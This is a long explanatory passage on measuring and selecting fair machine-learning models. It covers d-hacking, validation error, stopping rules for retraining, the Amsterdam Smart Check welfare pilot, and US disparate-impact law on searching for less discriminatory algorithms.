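The smallest measured gap would average 6.9 points with 10 variants, 5.0 with 100, and 3.5 with 1,000. Trying more variants makes the selected one look fairer, even though all of them are equally unfair.

In practice variants usually do differ, so part of the improvement is real. In the next table, the average gap stays at 10 points and the measurement error at 2, but the amount by which the true gaps vary changes.

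| Standard deviation of the true gaps | Smallest measured gap among 50 variants | True gap of that variant | Smallest true gap among the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 point | 5.0 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 2 points | 3.6 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

In the last row, choosing the winner reduces the true gap by 3.2 points, half the reduction measured on the validation data. Four times as many validation cases would halve the measurement error, and the chosen variant's true gap would average 6.0 points. More validation data therefore lead to a better choice of variant and a more accurate estimate of its gap.

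These figures assume independent errors, but developers normally test all variants on the same people. If the sample happens to contain unusually few honest claimants from group B who look risky, nearly every variant will appear fairer than it is. Errors shared by all variants do not affect the ranking. With a correlation of 0.75 between errors, the smallest of the 50 measured gaps averages 7.8 points instead of 5.5. But developers cannot detect the shared error by comparing variants, which is another reason to measure the chosen variant's gap on different people.

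In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 programs that classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong about the same image 85% of the time, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been unrelated. This implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. If errors in fairness gaps were equally correlated, the best of the 50 variants would show a gap of about 7.1 points.

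Reusing test data is riskier when developers adapt each new model to earlier results. For k models tested on n cases, the possible error is in theory around √(log k / n) if the developer fixes the models in advance, but √(k / n) if each can depend on previous scores. With 100 models and 10,000 cases, that is about 2 percentage points versus 10. In practice, researchers who built new test sets for popular image tasks found little or no overfitting from this kind of reuse. Their finding is more reassuring about overall accuracy measured on 50,000 images than about a gap between groups that may depend on a few hundred people.

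### A model that looks fairest on one split

D-hacking means picking a model whose good fairness result is due to chance in the test sample. Black, Gillis and Hall named it after p-hacking, in which researchers rerun an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate, but a careful developer who tests several models on a single split can also do it without noticing.

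To demonstrate the problem, they trained four types of model to keep the gap in selection rates between men and women small. They used 2,754 mortgage applications from the Boston area and the 1,000 loan applicants in German Credit. For each dataset they made ten random splits, training on 80% of the records and testing on the other 20%. The table compares the average gaps with those on the split where logistic regression looked best.

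| Selection-rate gap | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, one split | German Credit, average | German Credit, one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% | 8.92% | 6.27% |
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% | 9.22% | 0.80% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% | 8.59% | 3.59% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% | 8.13% | 5.01% |

Logistic regression had the largest average gap on both datasets, yet a lender that happened to use the split shown here would have considered it the fairest. The lender would not have noticed the problem from accuracy on the mortgage data, which was 92.56% on that split and 92.27% on average. Similarly, one of four neural networks had the largest average gap on the mortgage data, at 10.78%, but the smallest on one split, at 0.69%.

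It is less clear how much of the fall from 20.08% to 6.74% was due to luck in the test set, because each split also produced a newly trained model. If a quarter of the roughly 550 test applicants were women and the models approved about nine in ten people, chance in the test set would typically move the gap by about three points, far less than the 13-point fall. The model from that split may therefore really have been fairer than the other nine, and a test on new applicants could have shown whether it was. The lender would still have been wrong to conclude that logistic regression generally produces the fairest models.

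In German Credit, chance in the test set could explain much more of the gap in approval rates between men and women. If a model would approve 75% of men and 75% of women overall, a test set of 140 men and 60 women would still show an average gap of about five points, because the experiment ignores the direction of the gap. The measured averages of 8% to 9% are not far above that, and the differences between model types are too small to rank them.

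A developer can also leave the model alone and change how to evaluate it. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, illustrated this with models that predict whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. They varied three choices:

- whether to compare racial groups separately or combine all minorities into one group,
- whether to include the smallest groups,
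- which of seven populations to test, such as everyone, only Los Angeles or everyone except non-citizens.

Together, these choices give 28 ways to evaluate a single model with the same fairness measure. Simson and colleagues found that the results could differ vastly, so someone who reported only the best result could make a discriminatory model look fair. They propose a multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable combination and publishing the whole range of results. The same method can cover design choices, such as how to group ages and which features to exclude. Their study included nine of these, which gave 61,440 combinations.

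### Repeated splits, records and plans

Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers check fairness in the same ways they already check accuracy. One way is to repeat the random split, as in the paper's experiment, and report the average gap with a confidence interval. That average describes the training method, so the organisation still needs to test the model it will deploy on held-out data. Repeating the split also does not make up for a small dataset, because the splits reuse the same people.

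Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, extend repeated splitting to estimate the risk of exceeding a fairness limit. Their method has two loops:

1. Draw a random sample of the data, allowing repeats, and split it into training and validation sets.
2. Within the training set, draw many further samples, train a model on each and measure its gap and accuracy on the validation set.
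3. Return to the first step with a new sample.

With 50 rounds of the outer loop and 20 of the inner one, a developer would train 1,000 models. If 180 of them exceeded a five-point limit, the estimated risk would be 18%. However, a person drawn twice in the first step can end up in both the training and the validation set. With an 80–20 split, about 40% of validation cases would also be in the data used to train a given model, which can make a flexible model look better than it is. Developers can prevent this by assigning each person to one set before sampling.

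Panero and colleagues suggest scoring training methods with a loss that penalises excess unfairness more than excess fairness. Suppose each point above the five-point limit adds 0.9 to the loss and each point below it adds 0.1. A method that always gives a gap of 4 points has a loss of 0.1. A method that gives 1 point half the time and 7 points the other half has the same average gap, but its average loss is 1.1. An organisation that will deploy only one model has good reason to prefer the first method.

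Black, Gillis and Hall also want organisations to record every analysis they ran before choosing a model, and to report exploratory results separately from final ones. The number of variants tested is essential information because a measured gap of 5.5 points is good evidence if the developer tested only one, but in the example above it was the expected result of testing 50 variants with true gaps of 10.

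They also propose registering the measures and the testing procedure in advance, but note that this has known limits outside experiments. When the data already exist, a developer may have looked at them before writing the plan, and the date on the plan cannot rule that out. Looking early is much harder if another team keeps the held-out data and runs the final test.

### Evidence that selection can work

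The retraining experiment by Laufer and colleagues, described in the previous section, followed much of this procedure and narrowed the gap on held-out income data. Random forests lost no utility, and their gap fell further on average as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 100. The other two types of model lost some utility because the search did not consider performance, so a developer should apply the performance tolerance before comparing gaps.

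They also checked how often the variant with the smallest gap on the validation data had the smallest gap on the test data. Picking one of 100 variants at random would succeed 1% of the time.

| Method | Income data | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new training samples | 73% | 1.1% |
| Logistic regression, new training samples | 64% | 1.8% |
| Random forest, new training samples | 37% | 1.3% |
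| Random forest, new seeds | 30% | 0.4% |

On the income data, selection did far better than chance, although it usually did not pick the fairest random forest. On German Credit, it did about as well as picking at random. An organisation with 1,000 records can therefore expect little from this kind of search, but one with tens of thousands may benefit.

Laufer and colleagues also conclude that a developer who searches in good faith will often reject a variant that later turns out to be fairer than the chosen one. They add that penalising organisations for every such rejection would discourage them from searching.

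### Why new cases are the right standard

A search is meant to reduce unfairness for future applicants, but success on existing records does not guarantee that it will. Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose a lender has old records with known outcomes and records of recent applicants, and no two people have identical features. A rule could approve exactly the people in the old records who repaid, and every recent applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap in approval rates between groups on the recent ones, but it would be useless for lending.

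That rule differs from ordinary models only in degree, since a flexible model can also memorise its data. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that we can reasonably project to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap. Among variants of the same type, the one with better measured results is also likely to do better on new cases. Comparing different types is harder, because a complex neural network's results are more likely than a simple logistic regression's to come from overfitting.

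Data collected after launch are a poor basis for blaming a lender for its choice of variant. Suppose two variants look equally fair before launch, the lender picks one, and data from the first year show that the other would have had a smaller gap. Those data are useful for deciding which variant to use from then on, but the lender had no way to know the result when it chose. A critic who compares many variants on the new data can also find one that looks better by chance.

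### When to stop retraining

Another 100 training runs might always produce a fairer variant, so a developer needs a reason to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, compare the cost of one more run with its expected benefit:

expected gain = chance that the next model beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

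If a run costs $1,000 and the organisation values each percentage point of gap reduction at $10,000, it should stop once it expects another run to reduce the true gap, not just the measured one, by less than 0.1 points.

The developer does not know either part of the formula, so the rule replaces both with upper limits. The improvement cannot exceed the current best gap, since a gap cannot shrink below zero. As for the chance of beating the best model, before any results are in, the 101st model has a one in 101 chance of being the best so far. But a developer who checks after every model might stop after an unlucky run of poor ones. The rule therefore uses a higher limit, which holds at every stage of the search at once with a probability of 1 − α. After t models (for t above 1), it is

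1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

With α at 5%, the limit is 44% after 10 models, 7.4% after 100 and 1.0% after 1,000. If the best gap after 100 models is 8 points, the expected gain is at most 0.074 × 8, or 0.6 points, so the organisation in the example would continue. If the best gap stayed at 8 points, the organisation would stop after about 770 models. It could stop after about 350 if it assumed that, below the current best gap, smaller gaps are no more common than larger ones, because the average improvement would then be at most half the current gap.

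Hays and colleagues tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage data with three types of model. They treated each full dataset as the whole population so they could calculate true gaps, and gave the developer a sample of 3,000 records. They trained 5,000 models of each type on each of 45 such samples. The gap often varied by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points.

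After about 60 models, the true gain from each extra model was only hundredths of a percentage point in every combination of dataset and model type. In several combinations, it was extremely small after fewer than 10. Because the rule relies on few assumptions about the models, it typically continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and for even longer with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

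Sixty models is not a general stopping point, however. At a gain of 0.05 points per model, the next 100 models could add as much as five points, though the gain would normally shrink. Training cost only about $0.00004 per model in these experiments, so on cost alone a developer could justify continuing for much longer. Industry datasets are often far larger, which makes each run more expensive and probably reduces the variation between models.

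The rule also has two technical conditions. First, each model must be an independent draw from the same training procedure, so the developer cannot use earlier results to decide what to try next. Second, as the best measured gap falls, the amount by which chance understates the winner's true gap must not shrink. Hays and colleagues consider the second condition natural, but a developer cannot check it without knowing the true gaps. Even when both conditions hold, the rule shows only that more retraining of the same kind is not worthwhile. A new feature or a different prediction target might still help.

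### People whose result depends on the choice

An office has a reason to prefer fairer variants, but this does not fully answer the earlier objection that an equally accurate model would have treated a person differently. If two equally accurate variants also have the same gap and only one flags a particular claimant, her treatment is still arbitrary, even if the office chose carefully.

The 78 models that Singh and Castillo assembled gave quite different weights to the features, but a random pair of them still agreed on 91% of people. If the models were each wrong about 30% of people and spread their mistakes as evenly as possible, a random pair would agree on only about 57%. At least one model disagreed with the others on around 570 of the 1,881 people released in 2019. Most of these people were borderline cases, so a group with many borderline members is more exposed to arbitrary results.

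Averaging the models or combining them by vote makes the result depend less on any one training run. Singh and Castillo object that a combination of many models is harder to explain, which matters in decisions about prison. Combining models can also create a gap in selection rates between groups that none of the individual models had. Suppose three variants each select 40 of 100 people in both groups. In group A they all select the same 40, so a majority vote also selects 40. In group B, 80 people get one vote each and 20 people get two, so the majority vote selects only 20. The gap rises from zero to 20 points. The office should therefore test the combined model as a new variant.

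Abstaining means referring a case to a person when the models disagree. This suits decisions that staff can review properly, but if the office in Catalonia had required unanimity, staff would have had to review around 30% of cases. Reviewers may be no more consistent than the models. If one group has more borderline cases, its members will wait longer for an answer, so the office should compare referral rates and final decisions across groups.

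Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns. They argue that when a decision can punish someone, the institution should bear the cost of uncertainty, much as courts resolve doubt in favour of a defendant. These are the results for people released in 2019:

| | Single models without a fairness search, average | Lowest score from 78 models |
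|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap in false positive rates | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap in false negative rates | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

The rule would wrongly label about 200 fewer people as likely to return to prison, but miss about 75 more who did return. Its accuracy, averaged over the group who returned and the group who did not, was better than that of combining the models or picking one at random for each person. Part of its success probably comes from correcting the models' tendency to overpredict returns to prison. About 55% of the people in the training data had returned, compared with 29% in the test data, because the researchers could not yet confirm who from the later training years had stayed out. Raising the threshold of a single model would also have flagged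 fewer people, so an organisation should compare the two options. The rule also becomes more lenient with each model added, so the number of models is a policy choice.

The last reply is to accept some arbitrariness. Any threshold treats some people with nearly identical scores differently, and using one variant at least applies the same rule to everyone. This is easier to defend when the stakes are low, when people can appeal, or when someone refused by one organisation can apply to another that uses a different model. It is hardest to defend in prisons and welfare offices, where people can't turn to another organisation. An organisation that accepts this arbitrariness can still measure how many people would get a different result under another finalist, and give those people a quick way to have the decision reviewed.

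## Trial runs before full deployment, and the Amsterdam welfare case

Held-out data show how a chosen variant would have handled past cases, but not how it will handle future applications or what staff will do with its flags. To find out, an organisation can start with a silent run, in which the model scores real cases as they arrive but the scores affect nobody. It can then run a pilot, in which staff act on the scores for a limited time or a limited number of cases.

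### What each stage adds

A silent run tests the model on current applicants, using the data available when they apply. Stored records are often more complete than that data because staff have since filled in the gaps. The run also shows how many people the model will flag. An office that expects 40 flags a week and gets 120 can raise the threshold before anyone is harmed.

Finding out whether the flags are right takes more work, because someone has to check the cases. Checking the flagged cases is enough to calculate the false positive share and the false discovery rate. The false positive and false negative rates also depend on the cases the model didn't flag, so the office needs to check a random sample of those too. Suppose a model flags 200 of 2,000 applications, and 80 of the flags are right. Staff check a random 300 of the other 1,800 and find 12 problems, which implies about 72 among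 all 1,800. The estimated false negative rate is 72/152, or 47%, and the estimated false positive rate is 120/1,848, or 6.5%.

A pilot also shows how staff respond to the scores, which they may trust too much or ignore. Staff may also check flagged applications more closely and find mistakes they would have overlooked in others, which makes the flags look more accurate than they are. The office can limit this by giving investigators a mix of flagged and unflagged cases without telling them which is which.

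### What to compare the pilot with

Comparing the pilot with last year's results confuses the effect of the model with changes in who applies. A better test is to send a random half of the applications to the model and the other half to caseworkers, and have the same investigators follow up both. The office can also investigate a small random sample of all applications, which shows what the model and the caseworkers both miss.

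Alternatively, the model and a caseworker can each screen every application. This paired comparison is more precise, but it exposes more people to an investigation if the office follows up every flag from either source. It also works only if the caseworker decides before seeing the model's result.

### Rules for stopping

Before a pilot starts, an office should decide what would make it pause or stop the trial. It might pause if weekly flags exceed the caseworkers' usual number by half, and stop if the model wrongly flags one group clearly more often than another. It also needs to decide after how many applications the pilot will end and what results would justify a launch.

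Checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If an office tests for a gap at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten. To keep the overall chance at 5% over five checks, the office would have to raise an alarm only when the p-value is below about 0.016. It may reasonably accept a overall chance above 5% if an alarm only pauses the pilot, since a needless pause usually does less harm than weeks of wrongful investigations.

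Launching the model requires passing the stricter test described earlier, in which the whole confidence interval lies within the office's limit. A pilot that ends with an interval too wide to fit within that limit has not passed, even if nobody saw a reason to stop it.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, went through both stages. The city began designing it in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). At the time, caseworkers screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

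The model was an explainable boosting machine, which builds a score mainly by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see which features raised it. Its 15 features covered things like assets, income, earlier benefits and housing. The city had considered more, including age, but dropped some after criticism from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the project stopped, arguing in March 2022 that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

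The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases because they looked suspicious, so more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. The city also admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement, as Lighthouse Reports found, so the data may have contained label bias.

### The measure and the first model

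The city chose to equalise the false positive share and rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency. The first model's four rates, given earlier from Lighthouse Reports' analysis, are enough to reconstruct its confusion matrix:

| Per 100 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 20.9 | 35.4 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 13.7 | 17.7 |
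| Not flagged, worth investigating | 26.1 | 24.4 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 39.3 | 22.6 |

In these data, 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. Both figures are far above 7%, so the matrix probably describes a selected set of cases rather than ordinary applicants.

The gap is 4 points by the city's measure and 18 points by the false positive rate. Only 40 in 100 non-Dutch applicants had nothing worth investigating, compared with 53 in 100 Dutch applicants, so fewer of them could be wrongly flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have met the city's standard but still flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had nothing worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

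This weakness matters less in live use, where few applications need investigating. If 5% of one group and 9% of another need investigating, a false positive share of 10% in both groups gives similar false positive rates of 10.5% and 11.0%. The false positive share is also practical, because the city could calculate it by checking only the flagged cases.

### The test on recent applications

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This resembled a silent run, except that the applications were up to a year old.

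The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before launching a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants.

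The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse.

The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the city's measure. The developers had not tried to correct any other gap. The model was still more likely to wrongly flag men, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against a combination of groups, such as women with a migration background.

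Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, described the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In internal tests, the model had also been 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### The pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the city ran all incoming applications through the reweighted model from June to August 2023, though the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, lists the pilot as running from April to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. When it flagged one, an enforcement employee first checked whether the application needed investigating. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third made the final decision. The harm from a wrong flag therefore depended partly on how well the first check worked.

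The direction of the bias changed:

| Test | Wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch applicants |
| First model, 2021–22 applications | Men, non-Dutch applicants |
| Reweighted model, 2021–22 applications | Men; nationality groups about level |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Women, Dutch applicants |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the chance that an investigation was warranted.

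The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are compatible if the city measured false positives as a proportion of the people flagged. Suppose caseworkers flagged 100 people for investigation, of whom 55 had done nothing wrong, and the model flagged 130, of whom 70 had done nothing wrong. The proportion would fall from 55% to 54%, but 15 more people would face a needless investigation.

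A proper comparison group would have settled much of this disagreement. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The process in the register fits the Lighthouse Reports account better, since an employee who checks an application because the model flagged it does not judge it independently.

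### Why the number of investigations rose

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, and the training data make this plausible. A model that learned from data in which half the cases were worth investigating will give scores that are too high if the true share is 7%. Assuming that cases with the same outcome look alike in both settings, the correction is

true odds = odds implied by the score × (0.07/0.93) / (0.50/0.50)

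Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 implies odds of 1.27, but the true odds at that threshold would be 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of needing an investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

The correction is only a rough guide, because 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, not the share that needed investigating. The assumption is also doubtful. If the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants had carried over to 1,000 applicants of whom 70 needed investigating, it would have flagged about 270 people, 240 of them wrongly. The pilot's flags were apparently right far more often than this. Most ordinary applications probably look less suspicious than the investigated ones the model was trained on.

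A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it could have narrowed or widened the gap between women and men, depending on how each group's scores were distributed.

### Why the bias changed direction

Reweighting alone does not explain the reversal. On the 2021–22 applications, the reweighted model treated nationality groups about equally and still wrongly flagged men more often than women. The gaps against Dutch applicants and women appeared only in the pilot, when the same version processed new applications. The reversal must also reflect differences in the applicants, differences in how staff judged them, or chance.

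Chance is a more plausible explanation for the pilot's difference between women and men than the published accounts suggest. Lighthouse Reports obtained confusion matrices for each group, but its written analysis gives only percentages for the pilot, not the numbers of women and men. The following calculation assumes 800 of each and shows how often chance would produce a difference of at least 22% in either direction.

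| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 34% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 16% |
| 15% | 18.3% | 8% |
| 20% | 24.4% | 3% |

The 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of men. If the model flagged 14% of people, twice the caseworkers' 7%, and half of those flags were wrong, it would wrongly flag only about 7% of men, and the difference would not be significant.

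The full swing, from 14% more wrong flags for men to 22% more for women, is larger, but it also includes the chance error in the earlier test. With false positive shares of about 10% and 1,600 applications in each test, chance would produce a swing that large about one time in ten. The reversals in several groups add less evidence than they seem to, because the groups overlap. A few extra wrong flags on Dutch women would change the results for both sex and nationality. So these percentages don't establish that the reversal exceeds chance, and for women and men it may well not.

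If the reversal was real, a change in applicants could have caused it. The earlier applications came from a period that included Covid-19 lockdowns, and the pilot covered a few months of 2023. Comparing the 15 features in the two periods would help test for such a change without requiring any outcomes. The reweighting could also have overcorrected. If caseworkers had investigated non-Western applicants in a way that made them look riskier in the training data than they would among all applicants, weights that cancelled this pattern would push the model too far the other way on new applications.

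Noisy labels could produce the same result even if the model were fair. Suppose it flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 in each group have done nothing wrong. If staff clear all 50 innocent Dutch applicants but wrongly find fault with 10 of the 50 innocent non-Dutch applicants, the records will show 50 false positives among Dutch applicants and 40 among the others. Dutch applicants would appear 25% more likely to be wrongly flagged, although the bias lay with the staff. The pilot's gaps ran in the same direction as those in the caseworkers' own decisions, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Having two people judge a sample of cases without seeing the applicant's name or nationality would test it directly.

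Correcting only for nationality explains the least about the reversal. It can account for the wider gap between parents and others that appeared after the reweighting, but not for why the nationality bias changed direction in the pilot.

The underlying numbers are also somewhat uncertain. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent it code to run and received only totals. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data. Some results differed by more than rounding, though the reporters considered them substantively the same. An organisation can avoid this reproducibility problem by storing the exact data, code and model used in each test.

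### Whether fixing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse Reports concludes from the case that when groups differ in how often they need investigating, reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. This happened in Amsterdam, where the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially after the reweighting. But an earlier example showed that the theorem on conflicting measures does not make this trade-off inevitable.

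The first model's figures provide another counterexample. Suppose 47 of 100 Dutch applicants and 60 of 100 non-Dutch applicants are worth investigating. A different model might correctly flag 23 Dutch and 32 non-Dutch applicants, and wrongly flag 14 Dutch and 16 non-Dutch applicants.

| Gap between groups | First model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 11.0 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
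| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 13.6 points |
| False negative rate | 14.8 points | 4.4 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.5 points |

Every gap narrows, and overall accuracy stays at 59%. Only a search could show whether Amsterdam could have built such a model from its 15 features. The mistaken rule matters because developers who believe it have a reason not to search.

### The decision to stop

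In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was ending the pilot. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, his reason was that unintended discrimination could not be ruled out with certainty. The city council agreed the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

A longer pilot would have made the measurement more reliable. The city would have needed about 3,200 women and 3,200 men, four times as many people as the pilot covered, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive shares of 10% and 12.2%. At the pilot's pace, reaching that number would have taken between one year and about 20 months, depending on which dates for the pilot are right.

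Extending the pilot could not have provided certainty, though. Even if the model's false positive share were 10% for both women and men, showing that the two shares differed by no more than one percentage point would take about 38,000 applications. Amsterdam has around 35,000 welfare recipients. A city that wants a usable rule has to decide before the pilot starts how large a gap it would tolerate and what risk of error it would accept.

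The pilot worked as a safeguard. In tests on stored data, the model had looked fairer and more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it increased investigations with little or no gain in accuracy. That was reason enough to stop, whether or not the model was biased, because the city's main aim had been to investigate fewer people. By then the pilot had covered about 1,600 applications, and the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The pilot was much less useful for measuring bias, since it was too small and lacked a proper comparison group.

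Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center that stopping meant choosing to return to a process with its own biases. The city had tried to correct the model's bias but had made no systematic attempt to correct the caseworkers'. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the council from around mid-2024, describes a plan to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias played a part. Random checks would have been just as useful during the pilot, because they would have shown how often each group's applications really contained problems.

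Critics of the project do not think a better pilot would have made it acceptable. De Zwart questioned whether a city should use past behaviour to judge vulnerable people at all, and suggested building a model to find residents who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission similarly urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling, as reported in NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The following month, Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) called for a ban on such profiling by public authorities, including in social security. A trial can measure how evenly a model distributes wrongful investigations, but these objections apply even if the distribution is perfectly even.

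## What the law requires and what organisations do

Amsterdam could decide for itself how much risk of bias to accept. American lenders, employers and landlords have less freedom because civil rights law can make them liable for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, as when a lender adds points to the scores of white applicants. Disparate impact means an unjustified difference in effect on a protected group, whatever the intent. A lender whose model ignores race but refuses far more Black applicants may be liable for disparate impact, and the existence of a fairer variant can decide the case.

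### The three steps of a disparate impact case

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) describes a procedure that is broadly the same in employment, housing and credit law. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants.

1. A rejected applicant shows that the model has a disparate effect. Here the adverse impact ratio is 0.70.
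2. The lender shows that the model serves a legitimate business need, for instance because it predicts defaults well.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the same need with less disparity, such as a variant that predicts defaults equally well but approves 60% and 51%, a ratio of 0.85.

No statute gives a figure for how well the alternative must perform. Some courts in employment cases have asked for one that is equally effective. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has suggested "comparably effective", and the federal housing department, HUD, rejected the stricter "equally effective" standard for housing. A company can't always reject an alternative because it costs more. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court held that avoiding some extra administrative expense could not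 justify an otherwise unlawful practice. Later courts have rejected expensive alternatives, particularly when it was unclear whether they would reduce the disparity. A company that rejects any alternative that performs even slightly worse than its preferred model might therefore find that a court disagrees.

The third step usually falls to the person suing, who has neither the lender's records nor its training program.

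### The proposed duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that the company should be responsible for searching for less discriminatory alternatives before deployment. To justify its model at the second step, it would have to show that it had made a reasonable search. The plaintiff could still point to an overlooked alternative at the third step. They reason that a model is hardly "necessary" if reasonable effort would have turned up an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. Developers already train and compare many versions to improve accuracy, so measuring the disparity for each adds little work.

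The proposed duty to search for alternatives has some support in older law. *Lorillard* required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the complaining party's task, and in 1991 Congress put a version of that rule into employment law. But federal guidelines from 1978 expected employers to look for alternatives when validating a selection test, and in 2006 an appeals court still treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden. In 2013 HUD left the burden with plaintiffs, reasoning that neither side should have to prove a negative. A duty to search partly meets HUD's concern, since a company would have to show what it tried rather than prove that nothing better exists.

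The paper's claim that a fairer and equally accurate model almost always exists is harder to accept. Theoretical guarantees can include rules that no real model could apply, and models found by searching small datasets often fail on new cases. A company that found no better model may therefore have searched honestly. There is still a case for requiring companies to search, because nobody can know in advance whether a particular model has a better alternative.

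The main practical example is Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. It agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found that approval rates were significantly lower for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried different subsets of the model's features and different settings, and found several variants with smaller disparities. It treated a variant's performance as equivalent if it fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's performance. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, objecting that it would unacceptably compromise accuracy.

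A lender can't easily insist on a difference in performance that its own measurements cannot detect. But a margin based on what it can detect is wider when there are fewer test cases, so a lender with less data would have to accept a larger possible loss. A tolerance based on consequences, such as the extra defaults a lender can afford, avoids this problem.

The work took nearly two years even with Upstart's cooperation, and the company changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative. A plaintiff facing an uncooperative lender would probably have more difficulty.

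### Objections and replies

One objection is that a search could continue indefinitely. Black and colleagues reply that the law should require only a reasonable search, and that the company should document when it stopped and why. Whether a search is reasonable would depend on the company's resources, the methods available, what its competitors do and how large the disparity is. This standard makes the duty feasible, but a company cannot be sure it has done enough until a regulator or court decides. A stopping rule like the one Hays and colleagues propose could serve as evidence that more retraining would have gained little.

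They define an alternative as equally accurate, so adopting one would not mean accepting worse predictions, and the remaining cost is that of finding and installing it. They argue that a company should not be able to count money already spent on a model it should never have deployed, and that it should make any investment that pays for itself, such as collecting a new feature that both narrows the gap and improves predictions. Collecting new data can be expensive, though, and the reply gives less guidance on how much a small lender should spend, because the only standard is what is "reasonable".

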